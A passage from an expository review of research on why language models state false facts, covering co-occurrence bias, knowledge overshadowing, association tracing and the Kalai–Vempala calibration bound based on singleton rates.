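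Calling the arbitrary conclusions hallucinations is a little harsh. If every Parisian whose programming language the text mentions uses Java, Java is a reasonable guess for the next Parisian. But the experiment undermines any plan to remove the false conclusions by making models associate less, because that would remove the true ones too.

### Looking for the drift inside a model

In these experiments, the role of similarity is inferred from a model's answers. In *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025) tried to observe it in the model's layers, one by one. Their prompts came from Racing Thoughts, a set of test questions in which a small cue decides what an ambiguous word means. In one of their examples, the cue "river" decides the meaning of "bank".

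The method takes the list $h$ at the last position after each layer and calculates which words would score highest if the model stopped there. It keeps a handful of these words as that layer's concepts. To find how the concepts are connected, it identifies the word in the prompt that contributes most to one concept, replaces it with an unrelated word and runs the model again. If the probability of another concept falls, both concepts depended on the replaced word. The result is a small map of concepts for each layer.

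Bhatia and colleagues then sort the concepts into those that suit the intended meaning and those that suit the competing one, and calculate how much of the alignment belongs to the intended meaning:

$$\text{alignment score} = \frac{\sum_{v \in \text{intended}} |\cos(h, u_v)|}{\sum_{v \in \text{intended or competing}} |\cos(h, u_v)|}$$

The cosine measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. In Qwen3-0.6B, the map for the "bank" prompt still centred on "river" and "water" at layer 15. By layers 23 and 27, "money" and "finance" had replaced them, and the model gave the financial meaning. Across 750 prompts for each of four models, with between 135 million and about a billion weights, a higher alignment score at the last layer correlated with a lower error rate (−0.863).

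That correlation is less impressive than it looks because, at the last layer, the cosine between $h$ and a word's list is closely related to the score that determines whether the model writes the word. The alignment score therefore comes close to measuring the answer itself. The shift across the layers is more informative, because it shows that the correct reading is present halfway through and then weakens. The prompts also contain the cue that the model needs, so they test whether the contexts a word usually appears in can outweigh the one in the prompt, not whether a model can recall a birthplace.

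When a prompt described Elon Ganor, a little-known technology entrepreneur and photo artist, the model gave far more probability to Elon Musk. Similarity only partly explains this error, which is closer to recall. Many entrepreneurs resemble Ganor, and the model favored the most famous one who shares his first name.

Bhatia and colleagues also used a language model to judge how faithfully different methods explained the models' answers. Their method scored 0.71 on average, against 0.59 for the next best. This is some reason to prefer their maps to others, but it doesn't establish that drift causes false statements in general.

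Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Narrative*, studied what a model does when its input contains very little information. They used *sparse autoencoders*, tools that break a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts. The researchers fed ordinary text to Pythia-160m, a small open model, then shuffled the same text in blocks of 30, 10, 6 and 2 words, and finally word by word. The text activated more features as the blocks got smaller, with a peak of 81 extra features in layer 9 when single words were shuffled. An image model behaved in the same way when the researchers cut pictures into squares and shuffled them. Even images of pure random noise activated features for recognisable things.

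On this reading, a model with a weak input falls back on what it has learned from other inputs. At least some of the increase may have a more mundane cause. The researchers trained the autoencoders on ordinary text and pictures, so the autoencoders may need more features to describe activity they weren't built for.

A further experiment linked the features to false output. Gemma 2B-IT, a 2-billion-weight model from Google, summarised 1,006 articles, and an automatic scorer rated each summary from 0 (faithful to the article) to 1 (unfaithful). Suresh and colleagues used the features that were active while the model processed each article, before it began the summary, to predict whether the summary would score above or below the median. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The features at layer 11 gave the best predictions and accounted for 27% of the variation in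 the scores, while those at layer 18 had no predictive value.

The researchers then switched off the ten features, out of 16,384, most strongly associated with bad summaries and had the model summarise again. In the worst quarter of cases, the average score fell from 0.91 to 0.72. Because this was an intervention, it is stronger evidence than a correlation. But these cases were selected for having the worst summaries, so almost any change would probably have improved them somewhat, and 0.72 is still a bad score. The experiment also tested whether a small model summarised an article it was given faithfully, so it bears only indirectly on details that a model recalls from memory.

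### Does the structure make false statements inevitable?

Some critics think similarity explains nearly everything about these errors. The best known is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist. His December 2022 essay, *How come GPT can seem so brilliant one minute …*, discusses a passage in which OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote that the compact size of churros makes them good surgical instruments. Marcus suggested that the model roughly grouped churros with other small things, such as forceps, and that some small things really do allow more precision in surgery. The model had combined a real object with a real property that belongs to other objects. His later essay, *Partial Regurgitation and how LLMs really work*, describes models as machines for synonyms and pastiche, because they cluster similar things together in a space with many dimensions.

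Marcus's clearest example in *Why DO large language models hallucinate?* is a biography of his acquaintance Harry Shearer, who does many of the voices in *The Simpsons*. Google's AI Overviews correctly identified Shearer as the actor who played the bass player in *This Is Spinal Tap*. But it named the character David Stanhill instead of Derek Smalls, and described Shearer, who comes from Los Angeles, as a British actor. Marcus's explanation is much like the one for the Norrby example. Shearer is an actor, comedian and musician, and many people in those groups are British, so "British" often appears near words like these.

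The explanation is plausible, but nobody traced the error inside the model, and AI Overviews also draws on web pages, which may have contributed. Marcus's favourite case, a chatbot's claim that he has a pet chicken called Henrietta, has the same weakness. In *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument*, a reply to the AI pioneer, Marcus notes that a man called Gary Oswalt illustrated a book called *Henrietta Gets a Nest*, and suggests that the model "perhaps" confused the two men. That may be right, but one can find a near match for almost any mistake in a training set of trillions of words, so finding one afterwards is weak evidence.

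Hinton objected that networks can't paste together pieces of text because they store only weights. Marcus answered that he meant pastiche as an analogy, and that models do sometimes reproduce long passages from their training data. The similarity account doesn't depend on who is right, since it works even if networks store only weights.

*‘Not on the Best Path’*, Hoffmann's interview with Marcus, describes a 1998 experiment in which Marcus trained small networks to copy even numbers written in binary. The networks could copy new even numbers but systematically failed on odd ones. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so none of the training examples had a final 1. Marcus draws the broader conclusion that networks do well close to their training examples and badly far from them. This fits the Norrby case poorly, because a Swedish botanist's birthplace is a very ordinary thing to predict and the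 model still gets it wrong.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) takes the argument furthest. It replies to Kalai and colleagues, who blame the persistence of false statements on tests that reward guessing. Ackermann and Emanuilov argue that a transformer represents only relations between tokens, not the things they refer to, and must always produce a next token. The likeliest continuation is usually true where the training data is dense, but where it's sparse, the model fills the gap with something that fits, and no internal state corresponds to not knowing. They conclude that rewards can change how the model answers but can't remove the cause of its false statements.

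A model must always continue, but "I don't know" is also a continuation. Ackermann and Emanuilov concede that models can learn to produce it, though only as one more pattern of words that certain contexts trigger. Even so, a model can decline usefully if some internal signal tends to accompany its errors, whether or not that signal counts as knowledge. The signal could be a probability spread over dozens of towns, or the lower confidence about unfamiliar people that Zucchet and colleagues measured.

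Their experimental evidence comes from a "Licensing Oracle", a separate program that checks a model's answer against a database and blocks it if the database doesn't support it. On questions about American rivers and about philosophers, every answer that passed the check was correct. This result is a good argument for checking answers, but it is weak evidence about what a model can learn to do unaided, because a strict enough check would produce the same result with any source of answers, even a random one.

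*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, an earlier paper by the same pair (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025), has a related difficulty. It uses the example of a prompt that asks how Galileo influenced Aristotle, who lived some 1,900 years before him. A model may accept the premise because both names are associated with astronomy and philosophy, even though it gives the right dates when asked directly. But Ackermann and Emanuilov admit that the best models now seldom make this mistake, and GPT-4 already declined every prompt about impossible meetings in tests by Ravichander and colleagues. Ackermann and Emanuilov attribute the improvement to filters added on top of an unchanged structure, and predict that the errors will return in other forms. Since some errors always remain, it's hard to see what result would count against that prediction.

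A cause that all models share also can't explain why they differ. On AA-Omniscience, when Gemini 3 Pro didn't give the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of declining. Two versions of Gemini 4 rarely do this, though all three models are presumably transformers. This shows that a great deal can depend on training even when models share an architecture. It doesn't prove that Gemini 4 declines the right questions, because a model could get the same result by declining almost everything.

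### Predictions and gaps

In the weaker version of the account, similarity determines the candidates and something else determines which one the model outputs. Its predictions hold up fairly well. One is that errors should stay within the right category, as when Perplexity replaced the name of one baseball award with another's.

Errors should also be most common in the details that the category constrains least, such as dates, towns and titles, and rarest in grammar. When probability is spread across many answers, a model should give different wrong answers on different attempts, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday. It should repeat the same mistake when one typical answer dominates, as Italian did for Ceccaldi.

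Similarity between contexts doesn't explain which facts a model learns. "Charles Darwin was born in" resembles other sentences about naturalists as closely as the sentence about Norrby does, yet models get Darwin's birthplace right. The difference must come from how often the fact appears in training and how well the model stores and retrieves it. Similarity alone also doesn't explain why a model sometimes gives a wrong answer when the correct one was in its training data, as with the universities of US senators. That requires some associations between parts of the input and the output to be stronger than others.

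It also doesn't explain why the model names a town at all. In the Norrby example, the model's own probabilities support the sentence "She was born in Sweden," which is almost certainly true. But biographies of Swedish botanists rarely word it that way, so pretraining gives the sentence a low probability, and only later training can make the model prefer it.

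## How common associations displace rarer correct ones

A language model may have read the right answer many times and still give a wrong one, because the question's words are more strongly associated with the wrong one. Suppose somebody asks for the capital of Canada. Ottawa and Toronto are both Canadian cities, so both are candidates. If "Canada" appears near "Toronto" more often than near "Ottawa" in the training data, the model may answer "Toronto".

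### Words that often appear together

Kang and Choi (2023) called this tendency *co-occurrence bias* in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*. A model with this bias ranks a word that often appears with the subject above the correct answer. The Toronto error is a hypothetical example from the paper's project page, and their slides have another, in which a model names Hillary as Barack Obama's wife. They tested models on 41 kinds of relation and found that the models had trouble recalling facts whose subject and answer rarely appear together. Further training to counter the bias helped the models memorise the rare facts in that training but did little for other rare facts.

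In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu argue that the same bias makes it hard for models to learn new facts from a few texts. A model can learn that "Ottawa" and "Canada" often appear together without learning that Ottawa is the capital of Canada.

Another early study found a similar effect in a task that shouldn't require memory. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, gave models two statements and asked whether the second followed from the first. In one example, the first statement was that George Bush was the Governor of Texas, and the second was that he is a politician from Texas. The researchers then changed the first statement to "George Bush resided in Texas". The second statement is still true, but it no longer follows from the first, so "yes" becomes the wrong answer.

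LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times more likely to make this mistake if they had separately judged the second statement to be true. About a tenth of the altered statements happened to support the conclusion, so a few of these answers were correct. When the researchers replaced names with placeholders such as "location X", the models could no longer rely on remembered statements, and the frequency of the wording mattered more. They were 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 times more likely to answer "yes" wrongly if the first statement used rarer wording than the second. This shortcut often works because specific words tend to be rarer than general ones, and a specific statement often implies a general one, as "she sprints" implies "she runs".

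GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of the valid inferences with the original names, 66.5% when McKenna and colleagues substituted obscure names, and 55.3% when they substituted very common ones, although the logic was the same throughout. Presumably the model has more associations with familiar names, and these compete with the text it is given. The effect also appeared in LLaMA and PaLM, which had only been pretrained, so it doesn't depend on post-training.

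### Measuring the strength of an association

Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, extended the idea from pairs of words to any selection of tokens. A *subsequence* is what remains of a text after deleting some of its tokens and keeping the others in order. For example, "singer New York" is a subsequence of "The singer was born in New York". The association between a subsequence $s$ in the input and some piece of output $o$ is

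$$\Psi(o, s) = \log \frac{P(o \mid s)}{P(o)}$$

The numerator is the chance that the model's output contains $o$ when the input contains $s$, and the denominator is the same chance across all inputs. If a singer's name appears in 1% of a model's answers overall but in 20% of its answers to prompts containing a certain phrase, $\Psi$ is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. A value of zero means the phrase makes no difference, and a negative value means it makes the name less likely.

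Under an assumption discussed below, the associations add up:

$$\log P(o \mid \text{prompt}) = \log P(o) + \sum_{s} \Psi(o, s)$$

A model writes a false statement instead of a true one when the false one has the higher total. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the open model OLMo-7B describes a successful singer born in New York whose name begins with "El". Elvis Crespo would fit, but the model writes "Elton John", who is English. The table shows how this could happen, with invented associations and a starting probability of 0.1% for each name.

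| Words in the prompt | Elton John | Elvis Crespo |
|---|---|---|
| "successful singer" | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| "born in New York" | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| "El" | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Total | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Resulting probability | 9.0% | 5.5% |

Only the birthplace rules out Elton John, and it favours Crespo by 2.0. The other words together favour John by 2.5, so the wrong name is more likely. Sun and colleagues found that "Elton John" became even more likely when they added that the singer had never watched *The Lion King*. John composed songs for that film, and the association evidently raises his probability despite the word "never". If it added another 1.5 in his favour in the table, his probability would rise to 40%.

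The addition is exact only if the subsequences are statistically independent, both in general and among the cases where the output appears. Real prompts don't meet this condition. For example, "New", "York" and "New York" overlap, so the formula counts much the same evidence three times. The formula can even give a probability above 100%. If two phrases each raise a name's probability from 1% to 20%, the formula gives 400% for the two together.

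Sun and colleagues present this part of their work as intuition, not a rigorous proof. For simplicity, they also assume that the competing answers start with equal probabilities, which leaves out a famous name's most obvious advantage. An obscure name that rises from 0.001% to 0.1% has an association of 4.6, stronger than the 3 in the earlier example, but the model will still hardly ever write it. The sums are therefore better for illustrating how answers compete than for predicting which one the model will write.

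Sun and colleagues prove that a transformer could store associations like these. In their construction, each layer joins two short subsequences into one up to twice as long, and the last layer computes a weighted sum of the associations of all the stored subsequences for each possible next token. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that ordinary training finds them.

A separate argument about training applies to a simplified transformer. The product of two quantities limits how much training can correct an association: how often the subsequence appears, and how far the model's prediction is from the true frequency in the data. The limit for a subsequence that appears in one text in a thousand, with a prediction that is off by 10 percentage points, is about 110 times higher than for one that appears in one text in a million, with a prediction that is off by 90 points. Training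 can therefore refine a common association that is nearly right while barely changing a rare one that is almost entirely wrong.

### Tracing a false statement to its trigger

Sun and colleagues search for the subsequence of a prompt most strongly associated with a particular false statement to find out which words caused it. They make 512 variations of the prompt by replacing random tokens with ones that have similar embeddings. "Raymond" might become "Robert", and "born" might become "died". They then run the model on the variations and record which outputs contain the false statement.

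A prompt of 20 tokens has more than a million subsequences, too many to check. The algorithm therefore starts with single tokens and keeps the 20 with the strongest association. It then extends each of these by one more token from the prompt, keeps the best 20 again, and repeats.

The researchers tested the method on false statements that models made in response to HALoGEN prompts. They kept the half of each prompt's tokens that the algorithm chose and filled the gaps in four ways: with random tokens, with BERT's suggestions, with GPT-4o-mini's suggestions, and with new text that ChatGPT wrote around the chosen tokens. The score is the percentage of new prompts that produced the same false statement. For comparison, they repeated the test with tokens chosen by established methods that rate each token's importance in a single prompt.

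| Prompts | Llama-70B, traced | Llama-70B, best other method | OLMo-7B, traced | OLMo-7B, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 29.0 | 4.9 | 17.3 | 1.0 |
| Scientific references | 30.1 | 14.7 | 48.4 | 27.4 |
| Software packages | 47.5 | 34.0 | 39.7 | 33.5 |
| Counting | 86.8 | 58.4 | 75.5 | 64.1 |
| Average of all seven kinds | 46.5 | 19.8 | 42.5 | 27.5 |

The averages make the method look slightly better than it is. It searches for tokens that reproduce the error across many prompts, which is what the test measures, while the other methods explain one prompt at a time. Some errors are also easy to reproduce. A wrong count is a small number that a model may well repeat for other reasons, and even the weaker methods reproduced more than half of the wrong counts. The biography results are more convincing, because a specific false claim about a person is unlikely to recur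 by chance, but even there the traced tokens usually failed to reproduce the claim.

When asked to summarise a paper from its address on the preprint server arXiv, without web search, GPT-4o instead described "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization", which introduced a very widely used method for training neural networks. The algorithm traced the error almost entirely to fragments of the address, including the digits "141". The number of every arXiv paper posted in the last three months of 2014, including Adam, begins with those digits.

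Sun and colleagues then put similar addresses into unrelated text. GPT-4o still named Adam when the address followed a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon or a jumble of random tokens in several scripts. They mention that such prompts can also produce other famous papers of the period. An address contains no clue to a paper's subject, so a model that doesn't firmly remember the exact number can only rely on what usually appears with similar numbers.

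OLMo-7B's training data is public, so the researchers could check whether the associations came from it. They calculated what share of the documents containing a trigger also contained the false output. This share had a correlation of 0.72 with how reliably the trigger reproduced the error, so it accounts for about half of the variation in that reliability. The result fits the idea that models learn these associations from their training data. The documents didn't necessarily make the false claim, since a document counts even if the trigger's tokens and the output appear in it for unrelated reasons.

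Sun and colleagues argue that their framework unifies fifteen causes of hallucination described by other researchers. That breadth is also a weakness, because any output, true or false, has some set of input tokens that makes it more likely. Finding a trigger therefore doesn't show that the answer should have been different. Comparing the trigger for the wrong answer with the trigger for the right one is more useful. If the wrong answer's trigger is much stronger, the model makes a confident mistake. If both have almost no strength, as with the invented botanist's birthplace, the answer is mostly luck.

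### When one true fact hides another

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a special case of this competition, in which a common fact and a rarer one share much of their wording. When asked for a "famous singer in North Korea", a model named Kim Jong Un, a politician. The words "famous" and "North Korea" are so strongly associated with him that "singer" had too little effect on the answer. The paper calls this *knowledge overshadowing*, and it can produce false statements even if everything in the training data is true.

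The *relative hallucination rate* $R$ is the rate at which a model wrongly gives the common answer to the rarer question, divided by the rate at which it correctly gives that answer to the common question. If a model gives the common answer to 45% of the rarer questions and 90% of the common ones, $R$ is 0.5.

To control exactly what the models read, Zhang and colleagues made up sentences from random tokens. Each group of sentences shared most of its tokens. Several of them led to one answer, and a single sentence, which differed in a distinguishing part, led to another. The ratio of common to rare sentences was 2:1, 5:1, 10:1, 25:1, 50:1 or 100:1. After training, the rate followed a *log-linear law*:

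$$R = \alpha \log \frac{P}{P_c}$$

$P$ is the ratio, and $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants fitted to the results. Under this law, multiplying the ratio by a given number always adds the same amount to the rate, so going from 2:1 to 10:1 raises the rate as much as going from 10:1 to 50:1. The law can only hold over a limited range, because a rate of this kind can't keep growing forever as a logarithm does.

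The same pattern held for model size and for the length of the prompt relative to the part that distinguishes the rarer fact. For example, "A famous singer in North Korea is" has seven words, and only "singer" distinguishes it from a prompt about famous North Koreans in general, so its relative length is 7.

The size of the training set is unclear. Zhang and colleagues give it as 19.6 million tokens in one place and 1.96 million in another, and they list 11,800 sentences. They describe a design with 100 groups for each of six ratios and six lengths, which would produce 118,800 sentences, so the listed number may be missing a digit. If the distinguishing part was always one token long, those sentences would contain about 3.9 million tokens, which is closer to the smaller figure. Zhang and colleagues also say they trained the models from scratch, but in an appendix they mention fine-tuning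 Llama-2-7B on the same data. All of these figures are tiny compared with the trillions of tokens in real pretraining, so the law's constants probably don't apply to commercial models.

The researchers also tested the law on ordinary language by fine-tuning existing models on invented facts. In one group, five events took place in Dubai and a sixth, a company moving its headquarters, took place in Istanbul. The models tended to answer "Dubai" for all six. The law fitted to the random tokens predicted the error rates in tasks like this with an average relative error of 8%.

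This design separates the effect of overshadowing from the effect of rarity. *Quantifying and Attributing the Hallucination of Large Language Models via Association Analysis* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that models made more errors about things that appear less often in text, but this could be just because the models had fewer chances to learn them. In Zhang and colleagues' groups, the rarer fact appears once whether it has two competitors or a hundred. If the error rate rises with the number of competitors, the competition must be part of the cause.

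The evidence from larger models consists of single cases. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o about a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, it correctly gave the cat a 0% chance of being alive. When they added a longer description of the box around the word "dead", it answered 50%, as in the famous thought experiment, where the cat starts out alive. DeepSeek-V3 named Kaplan, who wrote a better-known paper on scaling laws, as an author of "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures". The correct answer was Yi Tay. Both errors look like overshadowing, but nobody can count the competing facts in the training data because it is private.

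### Whether larger models do it more

Surprisingly, in tests of models with 160 million to 13 billion weights, the common fact displaced the rarer one more often in larger models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at compressing their training data into general patterns, and that this compression loses the rarer fact.

This is hard to reconcile with the fact that larger models are generally more accurate on factual questions. They also memorise more of their training data, according to earlier research that McKenna and colleagues cite. But $R$ covers only one type of error, in pairs of facts built to provoke it, so a larger model could make fewer errors overall even if a larger share of them were of this type.

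The closest thing to a replication suggests another explanation. In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained four models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights on random-token data of the same design. They measured overshadowing after every pass through the data instead of only once at the end. The rate often climbed to nearly 100% early in training and eventually fell to 0%. Larger models reached the peak sooner and recovered faster.

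Whether a larger model looks worse therefore depends on when researchers test it. Early in training, it may have learned the common pattern when a smaller model has not. Later, it may have learned the exceptions while the smaller model is still making mistakes. Zhang and colleagues write that they trained their models until the models stopped improving, which is hard to reconcile with a rate that eventually drops to zero. Perhaps their training ended before the recovery. The claim that larger models overshadow more is a better description of one stage of training than of large models in general.

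In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a higher ratio of common to rare facts made overshadowing start earlier but also end sooner, probably because they kept the total amount of data fixed. With 2.6 million tokens and six tokens per sentence, a ratio of 5:1 leaves room for about 72,000 rare facts, while a ratio of 100:1 leaves room for only about 4,300, which a model can learn much faster.

A plausible cause of the rise and fall in errors is the changing makeup of the training loss. At first, the common facts account for most of the loss, so training concentrates on them. Once the model has learned them, the rare facts make up a larger share of the remaining loss, and training shifts towards them. As the errors declined, some attention heads (the separate comparisons that run in parallel within a layer) also began to give more weight to the one token that distinguished the rare fact. Similarly,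 the plateau in Zucchet and colleagues' experiment ended as attention to people's names increased.

Huang and colleagues think overshadowing persists in real models because the training data is so large and varied that recovery never finishes. More data did slow recovery in their own tests. But their training repeated every rare fact on each pass through the data, whereas ordinary pretraining may include a rare fact only once. If recovery depends on repetition, it might not even begin in ordinary pretraining.

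### Bringing the displaced fact back

If overshadowing causes an error, strengthening the neglected word should correct it. Zhang and colleagues built a method called CoDA on this idea. It removes words from the prompt one at a time and checks how much the model's predictions change. For example, a Qwen model answered "Who is a very famous African researcher in machine learning area?" with the name of the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio. If the rest of the question overshadowed "African", removing that word should change the predictions very little.

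The method then compares each candidate's probability with and without the neglected word:

$$\text{score}(y) = \log P(y \mid \text{full prompt}) - \log P(y \mid \text{prompt without the word})$$

Suppose that Bengio has a probability of 30% with the word "African" and 35% without it, while an African researcher has 5% with it and 0.5% without it (these numbers are invented). Bengio's score is −0.15 and the other researcher's is 2.3, so the method selects the African researcher. To avoid promoting nonsense, it excludes candidates with less than a hundredth of the top candidate's probability.

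The method raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 21.6% to 49.5% on a test made from the random-token facts, and Llama-2-7B's from 41.4% to 65.0% on questions about when invented events happened. The method adds no information and only changes how the model chooses between its own candidates, so the models must have stored many of these rarer facts.

Huang and colleagues got a similar result by cutting connections inside a model with 410 million weights. A reduced version gave the correct answer where the full model had given the common one. This is weaker evidence than CoDA's scores because they showed it on selected examples and chose the number of cuts that most favoured the rarer answer.

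CoDA made much less difference on ordinary questions. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose only from 56.0% to 56.3% on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and from 22.1% to 24.3% on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. If a stronger association were suppressing the right answer in most of the model's errors, accuracy would probably have risen more, although CoDA may miss some cases of overshadowing. For many of those questions, the model had probably never learned the answer well enough for CoDA to recover it.

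## Why facts seen only once in training are stated wrongly

A model can get a fact wrong because its training text contains too little about it, even when no stronger association competes with that fact. People's birthdays are the standard example, because a model can learn a birthday only from a text that states it, and most birthdays appear in few texts or none.

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model that fits its training text well must make false statements at a certain minimum rate, even if every sentence in that text is true. The minimum depends on how many facts appear exactly once in the text. In their *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues extended this result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training text, a model that has only been pretrained should get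 at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

### Sorting valid statements from errors

The proof starts with the task of judging whether a finished statement is valid, which is easier than writing one. Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of errors, both limited to plausible text. "I don't know" counts as valid. Each item in a test is equally likely to be a valid statement or an error. Valid statements are drawn as often as they occur in the kind of text the model trained on, while every error is equally likely to be drawn. A classifier has to label each item as valid or not.

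Any language model can serve as this classifier, because it gives every statement a probability. The rule is to label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. That threshold is the probability each error would get if the model spread everything evenly over the errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

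Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that a statement the model writes is an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test items that it mislabels ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their total probability in the source of the training text. When the model answers questions, $|V|$ becomes the largest number of valid responses to any one question, and $|E|$ the smallest number of wrong ones.

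A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". Suppose that a model mislabels 30% of the test items and that $\delta$ is 0.05. Then

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2 \times 0.3 - \frac{2}{364} - 0.05 \;\approx\; 0.54$$

so at least 54% of its answers about birthdays are false.

The factor of two arises because half of the test items are errors. Suppose first that the classifier accepts an error. All errors are equally likely in the test, so this one makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of it. But the model gives this error a probability above $1/|E|$, so the model writes it at least twice as often as it appears in the test.

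The classifier can also reject a valid statement. Valid statements appear in the test at half their natural frequency, so doubling the rate of these mistakes gives the share of real text that falls below the threshold. A calibrated model places the same share of its probability below the threshold, to within $\delta$. Very little of that probability can go to valid statements, because there are at most $|V|$ of them and each gets no more than $1/|E|$, so the rest goes to errors.

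In an extreme case, a model has no information about someone's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, slightly less than the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all, including the true one. It misclassifies every valid item and no errors, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 50%. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 99.5%, and the model's actual error rate is 99.7%.

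A model that always names the same wrong date is never right either, but its $\delta$ is 1, so the formula gives a minimum error rate just below zero. A low minimum therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy. A model can make any number of confident mistakes, such as those from overshadowing, without affecting the minimum.

### Estimating what the training text leaves out

To turn this into a prediction about birthdays, Kalai and colleagues need to know how often a model will be asked for a birthday that wasn't in its training data. They use the *Good–Turing estimate*, a statistical method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. It estimates the *missing mass*, the chance that the next item from a source isn't already in the sample. The estimate is the share of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once.

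The reason is easiest to see by setting one item aside. Suppose the training text states birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of these statements are about people whose birthday appears only once. Remove one of the 1,000 statements at random. The remaining 999 lack that person's birthday only if it was one of the 200, so the chance is 20%. A new statement from the same source is in much the same position as the removed one, so it too has about a 20% chance of being about somebody whose birthday the training text lacks. In symbols, if $p_i$ is the chance that a statement concerns person $i$ and $N$ is the number of statements, the expected share of singletons is

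$$\sum_i p_i\,(1-p_i)^{N-1}$$

This is also exactly the chance that a new statement concerns somebody who is absent from $N-1$ earlier ones.

The 20% singleton rate is a share of statements, not people. If the other 800 statements are about eight celebrities, with 100 each, then 96% of the people in the text appear only once, but the rate is still 20%.

For people whose birthdays are missing, the training text gives no hint about which of the 365 dates is right. The classifier fails on them, and the first theorem turns that failure into false answers. With $\text{sr}$ for the singleton rate, the result is

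$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

which holds with a probability of at least 99%. The third term allows for chance in the sample, and it is larger than one might expect. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, a million birthday statements guarantee an error rate of only 7.7%, while 100 million guarantee 18%. The rule of "at least about 20%" is therefore for very large training sets. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some training method produces a calibrated model with an error rate not much above the singleton rate, so nobody can raise the minimum by much.

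This result uses the singletons to estimate how much is missing from the training data, and the errors in the proof come from birthdays that the model never saw. A model could memorise every birthday it saw once and still satisfy the theorem, so the result does not predict errors on the singletons themselves. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models also misstate facts that they saw once.

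### Spelling, capital cities and book titles

Spelling is regular, so the classifier makes almost no mistakes and the minimum error rate is about zero. Capital cities follow no pattern, but every capital appears many times in the training text, so the singleton rate (the share of facts that appear only once) is zero. Models rarely get capitals wrong. When a model names Toronto as the capital of Canada, the cause must be something other than rarity in the training text, such as Toronto's stronger association with Canada.

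The facts with high singleton rates are mostly ones that nobody would ask about in a quiz. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday because the reviews were good. If half of such posts appear only once, about half of the statements of this kind that a calibrated model generates will be false. Obituaries and the minutes of town meetings also contain many facts that no other text repeats. Collecting more text may not help much, because in many natural distributions the share of items that appear only once stays constant as the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicate documents from their training text, which presumably turns some repeated facts into singletons.

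Invented references to books and papers are among the best-known false statements that models make. Authors want people to read their work, so a title usually appears on a personal web page, in a CV and in several indexes. The singleton rate should therefore be low, and Kalai and colleagues accept that their singleton result doesn't explain these errors. They suggest that the network is a poor model for this kind of information, since it stores titles less reliably than a database would.

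*Trigram* models, a design from the 1980s and 1990s, are an example of a poor model because they predict each word from only the previous two. After both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model predicts the next word from only "out of". It can't complete the first with "her mind" and the second with "his mind", so it gets at least half of such sentences wrong however much text it is trained on. Modern models don't have this weakness, but they may have subtler ones.

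### What the theorem assumes

The training text in the theorem contains no falsehoods, although every real collection contains some. This assumption makes the result stronger, because false training data should only add to the errors.

Calibration matters more. A model that recites sentences from its training text, and nothing else, never makes a false statement if the text is true. But it gives seen statements 100% of its probability, when new text from the same source would give them only 80%. Its $\delta$ is 0.2, which cancels a singleton rate of 20%. So the theorem needs $\delta$ to be small. Pretraining pushes it that way, as the first section explained, because rescaling a miscalibrated model's probabilities lowers the loss. In exact terms, multiply the model's probability for every statement above the threshold by a factor $s$, and rescale everything so that the total is still one.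 The slope of the cross-entropy loss at $s = 1$ is

$$\frac{dL}{ds} = \hat{p}(T) - p(T)$$

where $T$ is the set of statements above the threshold, $\hat{p}(T)$ is the probability the model gives them, and $p(T)$ is their real probability. The size of this slope is $\delta$, so the loss is at its lowest only when $\delta$ is zero. The argument is about loss on the source of the text, though, and a model that reads the same sample many times can fit the sample at the expense of the source.

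Kalai and Vempala used a more demanding measure. They sort statements into groups $B$ to which the model gives similar probabilities, and compare each statement's probability $g(y)$ with the average real frequency in its group:

$$\text{Mis}(g,p) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{B}\sum_{y \in B}\left|\frac{p(B)}{|B|} - g(y)\right|$$

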